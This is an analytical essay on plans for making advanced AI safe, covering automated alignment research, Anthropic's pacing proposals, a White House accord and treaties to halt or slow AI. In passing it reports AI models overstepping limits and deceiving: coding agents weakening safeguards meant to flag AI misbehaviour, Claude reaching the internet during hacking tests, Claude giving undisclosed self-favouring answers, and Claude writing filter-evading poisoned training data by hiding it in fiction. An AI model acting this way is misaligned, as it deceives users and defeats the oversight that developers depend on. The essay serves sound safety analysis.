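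The best method improved scores on the hidden benchmark for all ten kinds of misbehaviour, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten, allowing up to eight hours for each proposal. Claude beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after 6.4 hours on average, and starting it from a human idea didn't help. Claude cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher.

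The comparison is biased in Claude's favor, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and Claude's score was the best of about 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. Anthropic adds that the methods may have harmed abilities nobody measured, and that it didn't test whether the improvements would survive a lot of further training. Still, Claude made real gains within days on problems that human researchers work on.

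### Which kind of research speeds up more

AI could speed up alignment research and still leave it further behind, if it speeds up capability research more. Suppose AI can do 90% of capability research ten times as fast as people, and people must do the remaining 10% at their old speed. A project that took a year would take 0.1 + 0.9/10 = 0.19 years, a speed-up of about 5.3. If AI can do only 60% of alignment research ten times as fast, because people have to check more of it, the speed-up is 1/(0.4 + 0.6/10), or about 2.2.

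Each year, capability research would then make as much progress as it used to make in 5.3 years, and alignment research as much as it used to make in 2.2. Faster AI wouldn't close the gap. Even if AI did its share of the work instantly, capability research would be ten times as fast as before and alignment research only 2.5 times.

The percentages are invented, and alignment may do better than this. Chen and colleagues' experiment had quick trials and clear scores, which also make capability research easy to automate. But they chose their ten problems partly because success was easy to measure, and they contrast these problems with harder tasks, such as finding information that a model has but leaves out of its answers. If the harder tasks are the ones that matter for superintelligence, humans could continue to do a large share of alignment research.

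A company can compensate by putting more people and computing power into alignment. OpenAI's staff did 77% more work on safety and alignment in September 2026 than in January, measured in workweeks, and EconoTimes reports that no other research area grew by as much. OpenAI attributes the increase to new hires, transfers and the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident. The increase is a welcome change of priorities, but it doesn't show that automation helped safety more than capability.

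Restricting an AI model may not shift computing power to alignment. When OpenAI restricted Astra in August, the model's use of computing power in the affected kinds of work fell by 59.2% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of what it had released, so the total hardly changed. OpenAI concludes that discussions about the pace of AI should cover what happens to computing power freed by new rules. A company relying on AI to solve alignment could commit in advance to using that computing power for alignment.

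### Can people check work they could not have done?

Supporters of the plan argue that judging research is usually easier than producing it. A mathematician may need years to find a proof that others can check in a week. If an AI claims to have found a flaw in a model, people can try the inputs it names and see whether the model misbehaves. OpenAI gave this argument for automating alignment research in 2022, before it set up the Superalignment team. Chen and colleagues' experiment fits the argument well, because people chose the benchmarks, Claude searched for methods, and people could see that the winning method worked without needing to be able to invent it themselves.

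The work also divides into many small steps, and experiments are fast. When a trial takes half an hour, researchers can usually spot a wrong idea the same day. Reviewers can get help from other AIs, and can measure their own reliability by planting mistakes in the research and counting how many they catch. The first AI researcher only has to align a slightly better one, so people never have to judge a plan for aligning a vastly superior intelligence without help.

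Critics reply that the most important alignment questions don't come with a benchmark. An argument that a new training method will keep a smarter AI honest can't be checked by definite rules, as a proof can, so it can be persuasive and wrong. Chen and colleagues give as a reason for avoiding such tasks that, when work is hard to supervise, flawed human judgement can let through errors made by an AI doing research. This can happen even if the AI isn't hostile, as long as it was trained to produce research that reviewers like.

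Bias can be just as hard to notice. Qureshi summarises an interview with Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, whose team asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave a lower probability if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not Google or OpenAI, and it didn't disclose the bias. A single answer would have looked objective. The researchers found the difference by asking several versions of the same question, which is much harder to do with a month-long research project. An AI that favoured its own successors in the same way could distort the evidence on whether they were safe.

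Errors can also pass from one generation to the next. If the first AI leaves a flaw in its successor's goals, that flaw will affect how the successor designs and judges the next model. In the optimistic case, a more capable researcher later corrects a small mistake, but a successor that has come to value its own goals has a reason to preserve them. In a similar, smaller-scale case, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI, according to EconoTimes.

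### A test that Claude learned to pass

Developers screen training data for harmful content before they use it. In October 2026, Anthropic tested how well such a screen would hold up against an AI trying to evade it. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, told Claude to write data that would pass the screen and still make a small research model misaligned. They let Claude practise against the screen, which resembled those Anthropic uses in production. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

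Claude was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it wants to sabotage its successors. Balcells Obeso and colleagues deliberately made the game one-sided, the screen is only one of several defences, and nobody deployed the resulting models. They count the result as a success for automated safety research because Claude found a gap that developers can now try to close. The researchers are applying similar methods to other safety questions.

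This also suggests that human review can miss problems in AI-made work. People reading the data would have found little to object to, but a model trained on it learned to misbehave. An AI that writes training data for its successor, as Claude already does, would have the opportunity to pass on misbehavior in this way if it ever had a motive.

The number of attempts matters as much as the quality of the screen. Suppose a screen catches 99% of bad submissions. If an AI makes 150 independent attempts to get a bad submission through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^150, or about 78%. An AI that learns from each rejection would do better. Developers should therefore limit how often an AI can try its work against a check, and keep some checks hidden from it, as Chen and colleagues did with their benchmark.

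People can also miss things when they use AI to search records too long to read. In July 2026 Anthropic used an AI-driven search to look for transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet during hacking tests. The search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth of the four break-ins, and the company found them only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then had software scan about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, which were too many for human staff to read. The wider scan found the four known cases and nothing else as serious, which is reassuring if Claude's review was reliable.

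On this evidence, people can check AI-made alignment research when an experiment can settle the question and the AI can't see the test or pass it by trying repeatedly. Using AI to solve alignment also requires people to check claims about how a more capable AI will behave once it has power, and no experiment has yet shown that they can.

### The plan against the five requirements

The plan has no clear end state. It describes how to get from one AI to the next, but not when to stop, who would control the final system or how to prevent its misuse. At best, the loop would solve the alignment problem in Carlsmith's sense for one developer. The plan doesn't cover what other developers do.

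The plan to use AI systems to solve alignment has a better specified causal chain than most. Each step has a purpose, and researchers have tried parts of several steps. But at one step, people have to accept research that they can't test. The plan includes no reason to expect that step to work, and every later step depends on it.

The actors are the companies, their rivals and the AI researchers themselves. A company has to use scarce computing power for alignment when capability research would earn more, and has to wait until the checks are finished. If Fortune's sources were right, OpenAI didn't keep its promise to the Superalignment team even in easier conditions. None of the companies' documents explains why rivals would give a company time to wait, although an agreed slowdown could provide it.

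OpenAI has done the most to act on a fallback plan. It says it will slow or stop development if it can't make its systems safe enough, and it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. But the pause was a response to an attack that had already happened. OpenAI hasn't published which failures in alignment research would make it stop, or what it would do if AI systems doing this research kept producing methods that didn't work on their successors.

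The companies have good indicators of how much research AI does but poor indicators of whether AI's alignment research is correct. OpenAI wants a law requiring companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. The same law could require them to publish the share of computing power they use for alignment and the share of planted errors their reviewers catch. If reviewers caught a smaller share as models improved, people would be losing the ability to check the work, and the company should not train its next model until the share recovered.

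## Safety-minded companies at the frontier and an agreed slower pace

Aligning each AI system with the help of the previous one takes time, and a company that fears its rivals may rush. Anthropic has tried to address this in two ways. Since its founding, it has aimed to be a careful company at the frontier whose example others would have to follow. Since September 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also argued that the whole industry must slow down.

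### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains why he helped found a company that builds something he considers dangerous. He thought it was a mistake to treat the chance of disaster from AI as fixed, because it depends on how carefully developers train a system, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. In his view, a company that did these things well could lower the risk from everybody's AI, including its rivals'.

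Amodei calls the mechanism a "race to the top". Anthropic publishes its safety techniques for others to adopt. Its reputation attracts staff and customers, and rivals match its practices to compete for both. Its published analyses of the risks help the public oversee the industry. Amodei stresses that the phrase does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei's most detailed example is hiring. Many recruits join because of some responsible practice (he calls it X). He asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason, and he says that after a few such messages those companies almost always become much more interested in X.

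The best-supported part of this theory is that a careful company can make money. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as winning the AI race, at a time when the company had made a profit for two quarters in a row. In November it went public in a record-breaking debut. Its shares were up about 8% on the morning Amodei announced that the next model would be late, according to The Straits Times (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself*, 2026). One morning's trading proves little, but the delay evidently didn't scare investors away. It is harder to say whether caution helped Anthropic succeed, because customers may simply have liked its models.

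The evidence that rivals copy Anthropic is more ambiguous. Other leading companies published their own versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to a model's dangerous capabilities. When Amodei promised in September 2026 to admit outside evaluators, Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would do the same (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). But OpenAI had already invited METR to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which gave it strong reasons of its own to accept evaluators. The evidence for the hiring mechanism is mainly Amodei's recollection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may cite a particular practice to show they would fit in at Anthropic, and so give other companies a false impression of how much it matters.

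Admitting evaluators is also a small sacrifice compared with stopping work. The most demanding promise in Anthropic's policy was to halt progress on new models if they outpaced its safety measures. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic weakened this promise in the third version of the policy, published in February 2026. PC Gamer quotes the company's reasoning that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Under the new version, Anthropic would still delay a dangerous model, but only while it has a lead. The reasoning may be sound, but in this case competition led a company that had set out to raise other developers' safety standards to weaken its own commitment.

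Amodei also concedes that the race to the top works best for the company in front, but that being in front speeds up the whole field. Suppose Anthropic's example cuts the industry's risk by a fraction *a*, while the extra speed raises it by a fraction *b*. Anthropic's presence then helps only if (1 − *a*)(1 + *b*) is less than 1. If its example cut the risk by 20%, the benefit would vanish once the extra speed raised the risk by 25%. Nobody has measured either number, and we can't observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic.

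Amodei also says that the race to the top works to some extent from behind, which seems to weaken the case for leading. Mowshowitz takes up this point, arguing that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers this a bad trade because Anthropic's idea of the "top" is still woefully inadequate. A defender could reply that rivals would have raced anyway, but that was easier to argue when Anthropic was a follower. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's own charts show that it now has an unreleased model from November that is well ahead of Fable 5.2, its best public model.

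### From a letter to a three-step plan

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Amodei asked for mandatory testing of advanced models, including for loss of control. Anthropic also raised the idea of a slowdown that month. Scientific American noted that it did so days after filing confidentially to go public, and that sceptics saw such warnings as a business strategy.

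The idea had wide support among people who build AI. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. The programmer Simon Willison later put the number at 1,324. The signers included Amodei and his co-founders Kaplan and Jack Clark, Pachocki of OpenAI, and Sutskever, by then at Safe Superintelligence.

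The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that it asked the government to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. Fortune (2026) suggests that the cautious wording may reflect how much the government was already intervening. Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full rollout of GPT-5.6. The government could therefore delay a product, but it had no comparable way to slow the research behind the next one.

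By September Amodei wanted the slowdown itself. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, which he thought every company should treat as its own failure. Anthropic had also had incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company had also temporarily stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models.

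In 2023, Amodei saw little sense in slowing down because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have taught researchers very little about dangerous AI. He now calls current models an almost endless gold mine for alignment research and believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

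His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each company would give embedded outside evaluators about the same access as its employees. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as the finished model. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China, while the United States keeps its controls on chip exports.

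Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators. Michael Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, writes that Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the essay within hours. Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, and Washington soon called the idea a hoax.

### The White House accord

Less than three weeks later, Washington brought the companies together on its own terms. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump prefers to artificial intelligence. The executives were Amodei, Huang, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of controls and audits that the accord recommends for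 companies with frontier models:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives all the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

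The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards, which is the closest thing so far to Amodei's second step. But the accord is voluntary and creates no laws, although it mentions that they might eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

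The four layers concern how carefully a company works, and none limits how fast it goes. The outside auditor also depends on the board to act on its findings. If the auditor found the controls inadequate and the directors carried on anyway, the accord would give nobody the authority to stop them.

### Five principles for a law

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, moves from promises to legislation. It proposes a US federal law with five elements:

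- **Risk assessments.** A company would assess a new frontier model before training it and before using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents publicly.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- **Embedded evaluators.** The law would require every frontier company to admit them.
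- **A speed limit.** A much more capable new model could not help to improve later models until a waiting period had passed.
- **Pacing the frontier.** Once models reached certain levels of capability, the government could block further training or use unless safety and security had improved to match.

Covering internal use matters because a model can speed up research for months before customers see it. The law would also need a good definition of a frontier model. 凤凰网 quotes Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, often far fewer, even though some advanced the frontier. A law that covered only models above that threshold would miss them.

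### Sixty days, fourteen days and six weeks

Amodei suggests an initial waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei calls this wait an experiment and says it may get longer. A law would bind rivals too, which explains the gap, but the gap also shows how little a company is willing to do alone even when its chief executive thinks much more is necessary.

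A wait delays progress by less than its own length, because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose the old model makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it three times as fast. During a 60-day wait, the company does 120 days' worth of unaided research instead of 180. The new model can make up the missing 60 in 20 days, so the delay is 20 days. In general, a wait of *w* days delays progress by *w* × (1 − old speed / new speed) days. At these speeds, a 14-day wait would delay it by a little under five days. The delays add up if there is a wait for every new model.

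*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives median estimates, with wide uncertainty, from the AI Futures Project's much more detailed model.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait from January 2027 | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days' wait throughout the takeoff | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

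The first row is based on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could try to avoid the wait by advancing in smaller steps.

The table doesn't show what happens during the 14-day wait. According to Parekh, Anthropic's staff can still use the new model for safety and security work, so the company's best AI is used for safety but not for developing its successors. If better AI tends to speed up capability research more than alignment research, a rule of this kind helps offset that, and a longer wait would offset more of it.

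Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The news reports agree on this, but all rely on Amodei's account. Constantin quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" among American companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

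Anthropic may lose much of its lead by starting a training run late, even though AI as a whole hardly slows down because the rest of the company's research continues in the meantime. Accepting that loss is a sign that its leaders mean what they say, but the size of the loss is a poor measure of how much time everyone else has gained.

Anthropic's reassignment of staff may be the more valuable part. It had already moved dozens of technical people from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability leads. It says it has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse.

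### Who sets the pace

Karpf, who has long written about the manifestos of technology executives, accepts that Amodei is sincere but complains that his concern gives way to commerce whenever the two conflict. Anthropic went ahead with its share sale, and Karpf thinks a company with investors to satisfy will revise any of its proposals that get in its way. Basu reports that Altman, by contrast, said OpenAI would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", though OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

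Karpf's best argument is about the evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors work because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Without that force, he expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in scandal. He predicts that evaluators who sit beside Anthropic's staff, with the same skills and perhaps a fifth of the pay, will eventually apply for jobs there. He also cites a critic who says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

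METR's report on Anthropic in November gives some support to each side. METR published a finding that many people would consider alarming, weeks before the company sold its shares. But Anthropic's redactions left outsiders unable to check much of the evidence. Anthropic told METR it was protecting information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Someone who wants a slower race should take that reason seriously, but it would also be a convenient excuse for hiding something embarrassing. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had happened, so readers at least know where their information is incomplete.

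The November essay answers part of Karpf's objection, because evaluators would have legal backing and the government could block a model. Karpf would still object to letting Anthropic design the rules. Sacks has a similar suspicion but appears to want the opposite remedy. Axios reported in December 2026 that he called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning a company shapes regulation to benefit itself.

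The charge has some basis, since the law would require rivals to do several things that Anthropic already does. But Parekh notes that the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which spares most start-ups. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and says that a company that obeys the rules should still be liable for harm it carelessly causes. A company seeking protection from competition and lawsuits would be unlikely to ask for either. The rules could still favour Anthropic over companies that reach the frontier later, so it matters that someone other than Anthropic writes the details.

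Other critics think the plan does too little. Lifland supports the waiting period but wants it to be longer. Lifland would also rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than rely on judgments about whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The science of assessing model risks is so immature that every decision to block a model would be disputed. A cap would be easier to check, but McCandlish's disclosure shows that companies can make a lot of progress with modest computing power.

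### Why Amodei rejects a pause

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI's benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. If Anthropic came to believe they couldn't, he says, it would stop.

The first reason is strong against a pause by American companies alone, but much weaker against a pause that China also observes, if each side can check on the other. The second is personal for Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. A pause would mean more deaths of that kind. The number would depend on how long the pause lasted and whether narrower AI could deliver some of the cures in the meantime.

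The strength of the other reasons depends on the third. If people can make advanced AI safe in a year or two, a long halt wastes lives. Lifland and colleagues do not think people are that close, even with AI doing much of the research. They would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing to it. Amodei's position therefore rests on a technical forecast that other well-informed people reject. His promise to stop is worth more if he says what evidence would change his mind.

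### What the time is for

The plan's end state is a world that enjoys the benefits of AI at a "very small" risk. Amodei doesn't say how small, and a limit that sounds strict for one model can be far too loose for an industry that keeps building them. Suppose five companies each train four frontier models a year, and each model has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Over ten years that is 200 models, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%.

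Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but the legal wait he proposes would delay full automation of AI research by only about two months on Lifland's estimate. Blocking models whose safety lags behind could supply the rest. But Parekh reports that Amodei puts the American lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months, so even if every American company cooperated, they could not take two extra years without falling behind. China would have to slow down as well, or export controls would have to hold it back for longer. The plan therefore depends on its third step once the first extra year runs out, and perhaps earlier. Amodei describes that step as something to attempt "to the extent this is possible". So far he can point to a hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but does not limit AI development.

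Each party would also have to make larger sacrifices as the plan proceeds. Companies have quickly agreed to evaluators and published principles, but a long wait would require them to give up far more. According to Constantin, the day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI did delay training its most powerful models in September, but only after one of them had got around security safeguards and reached the internet. OpenAI was reacting to its own accident rather than following Anthropic's example. If neither Congress nor rivals follow, Anthropic is left with something like Greenblatt's Plan C, in which one company uses up whatever lead it has.

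A developer can measure the length of a delay, but that doesn't show whether its models have become safer. Anthropic's safety roadmap has a better template for an indicator. In February 2026 the company set a goal of finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. It specified a deadline of 1 January 2027 and a method of comparison. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic finished in October, after comparing an automated system with reward programmes it had run on its biological safeguards between April and September.

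That goal concerns misuse by people, and Anthropic judged for itself whether it had succeeded. A similar goal for alignment would be harder to write, because models that recognise tests can pass them without being safe. Kaplan cites uncertainty about alignment as the reason for slowing down, so the condition for speeding up again should be a stated reduction in that uncertainty that outsiders could check.

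The first chance to use such a condition is coming soon. Amodei says that Anthropic will extend its pretraining delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. If the company published the results it requires before January, and let its embedded evaluators announce whether it had achieved them, it would find it much harder to start training merely because a rival had.

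## International agreements to halt or slow development

Amodei's plan leaves an understanding with China until last, but two other plans begin with one. MIRI has drafted an agreement under which the United States and China would stop advancing towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, and make everyone else stop too. Under the AI 2040 plan, the two countries would slow down together and reach superintelligence around 2040.

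### MIRI's halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes limiting the number of arithmetic operations anyone may use to train an AI.

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| more than 10²⁴ operations | banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | needs approval, and officials monitor it |
| less than 10²² operations | free |

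These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so a run of that size would be illegal. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they expect governments to adjust it.

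Governments would enforce the limits by controlling chips. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised, expensive processors, which are easier to find than software. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections, and officials would track new chips from the factory. Outside monitored sites, nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would need continuous physical access to the monitored sites until engineers had built tamper-resistant devices that could report what a chip was doing.

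The cap of 16 chips protects the ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations much better than it protects the approval rule for runs above 10²². An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them working at half capacity perform about 8 × 10¹⁵. They would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations but only two weeks to reach 10²², so someone with a small, legal set of chips could easily break the approval rule.

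Limits on computing would become less effective if research on algorithms continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a single H100 could do the work of 16 today after two and a half years, and a permitted training run of 10²⁴ operations would match one of 10²⁶ today after a little over four years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, produced roughly two years' worth of progress by itself.

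The agreement therefore also bans research that advances general AI or makes the limits harder to verify. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, few enough for governments to interview them and encourage whistleblowers. Inspectors would check that approved training runs used only methods on an agreed list, since a new method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research and propose it only because limits on chips can't work for long without it.

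The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that ran the agreement. Other countries would get security and access to permitted AI if they joined, and face sanctions if they refused. If a country kept working towards superintelligence, members could escalate to any means available to "disrupt, slow, or impede" that work. That wording covers sabotage and, presumably, air strikes. The proposal notes that countries have intervened before to stop violations of nonproliferation agreements.

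Scher and colleagues' 2025 draft agreement aimed to stop development before anyone trained an AI that could substantially automate AI research, because a ban on training doesn't restrict models that already exist. After that point, governments would also have to control how people run models, which requires more intrusive inspection. METR's report on Anthropic suggests that this point is close, if it hasn't already passed. An agreement signed in 2027 would probably need rules on the use of AI that the 2025 draft mostly avoids.

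### From the danger to the treaty

The case for a halt starts from the claim in the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) used the book's argument to stress-test a method from safety engineering. The method involves breaking a case into claims, arguments and evidence, and judging which of the case's simplifications are "true enough" for the decision at hand. When engineers can't measure a system directly, much of the support consists of theoretical arguments, and Barrett and colleagues want people to show how these connect to facts.

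Besides warning about the danger of superintelligence, the book also claims that a treaty is the best remedy and that governments need one now. Someone could expect superintelligence to kill everyone and still doubt either claim.

Scher and colleagues argue for an international agreement mainly on the grounds that the alternatives fail. If America paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If America and China stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, somebody else would probably reach the frontier within a couple of years. Handing alignment research to AI might work if companies became far more careful, but Scher and colleagues call it an irresponsible gamble. Defensive technology won't be enough either, because at least some of what advanced AI makes possible will favour the attacker.

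These are good reasons not to rely on the alternatives, but they don't establish that people should put most of their effort into a treaty. That also depends on how likely governments are to sign one, and Scher and colleagues agree that the political will does not exist. They expect it to appear once leaders understand the risk, because even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to persuade them. But leaders who accepted that figure would also want to know how much the treaty would lower it, and how likely enforcement was to start a war.

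There is better support for the claim that governments need the treaty immediately. Nobody can predict when a dangerous capability will appear, and each year of delay makes a halt harder to verify, because chips are spreading and governments may start building secret data centres. But a government that waits will have more evidence and better inspection tools. Scher and colleagues try to get some of the benefits of both acting now and waiting with a staged version, which starts with transparency and confidence-building and adds restrictions as political will grows.

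### What would end a halt

A plan for a halt has to specify when the halt would end, because people will stop supporting a halt that nobody knows how to end, and ending it too easily would make it pointless. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have succeeded at related problems for years, experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work, and governments have strong controls on misuse. One closely monitored global project would then build the more capable systems.

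The first two conditions are difficult to meet during a halt. A method's record on small models is weak evidence of whether it would work on a superintelligence, and the agreement bans training the intermediate models that would provide better evidence. Either researchers would have to rely on theory, or the global project would have to start before experts reached the consensus meant to authorise it. Governments could resolve this by letting the project raise the limit in small steps, but the draft does not specify the details.

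Past treaties offer little guidance on when an agreement to halt AI development should end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined eight arms and environmental agreements and found none that set conditions for ending once its purpose was achieved. They mostly cover what happens when a country wants to leave early. That makes sense for nuclear weapons, since few people hope for a time when everyone can safely build them, but supporters of an AI halt usually do hope to build the technology eventually.

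Finke would judge a condition for relaxing the limits on four criteria, in this order: whether it tracks the real danger, whether countries keep enough freedom to leave, whether everyone can tell when it has been met, and whether anything like it has worked before. The first and third conflict. A fixed date is clear but doesn't track the danger. A panel of experts could assess the danger, but governments might not accept its verdict. Companies would also work hard to satisfy the letter of any condition, whatever its purpose.

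Finke recommends a fixed period in which the limits are not relaxed, while a new organisation works out the conditions for what follows. That postpones the argument until people know more, and it may be the most governments could agree on at the start. But the end date would become a target for lobbying, and companies that expected the limits to lapse could spend the period preparing to race.

Countries could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began building one. The notice period protects members much less against a withdrawing great power that already has data centres. The country could plan a training run before giving notice and begin it on the day the four months ended.

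### The AI 2040 plan

The AI Futures Project wants to slow AI development but not halt it for decades. Its scenario begins with a deal in 2029 and includes a reason to expect each later step to work. *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, describes the steps as follows.

| Step | Why the authors expect it to work |
|---|---|
| The US and China make a deal (2029) | Chinese leaders also fear losing control of AI, and they are behind, so an enforced tie suits them |
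| They jointly control the supply of new chips | only a few companies design or make AI chips, all within reach of one government or the other |
| They find about 98.5% of existing chips | most are in enormous data centres, and sales records lead to many of the rest |
| They move the chips to monitored data centres | each side's auditors can check the monitoring equipment at the other's sites |
| They raise a shared ceiling on capability (early 2030s) | both countries raise it at the same rate, so neither falls behind |
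| They hold at the level of top human experts (mid-2030s) | guards and monitoring can contain such systems, though not a superintelligence |
| The AIs work on alignment | billions of copies can do far more research than people could |
| AIs take over some authority (around 2040) | aligned AIs would prevent people from breaking the deal or starting a nuclear war |

During the hold, the plan's safety depends on containing the AIs, so they don't have to be fully aligned. Their data centres would have such slow connections that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would monitor everything they did and report anything suspicious to people. Developers would keep the AIs' written reasoning readable, and would deliberately create misaligned models in sealed conditions to learn what such models try to do. If an AI made progress towards escaping anyway, people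 would be ready to bargain with it.

The early part of the hold has to produce AIs that people can trust to do honest research, since an AI can comply with the safeguards and still produce subtly flawed work. The plan gives developers several years to check that work, while a company racing its competitors might have weeks, but it doesn't provide a new way to check it.

The handover in 2040 is partial. People keep what Alexander calls the policy layer, so presidents and party leaders still make everyday decisions. The AIs get the "sovereignty layer", which includes nuclear weapons, and would refuse if ordered to launch them for no reason. The AIs would therefore have the final say over force, and people could govern only as long as the AIs let them. This may be safer than trusting every future leader if the AIs are aligned, but if people have misjudged them, the mistake is probably permanent.

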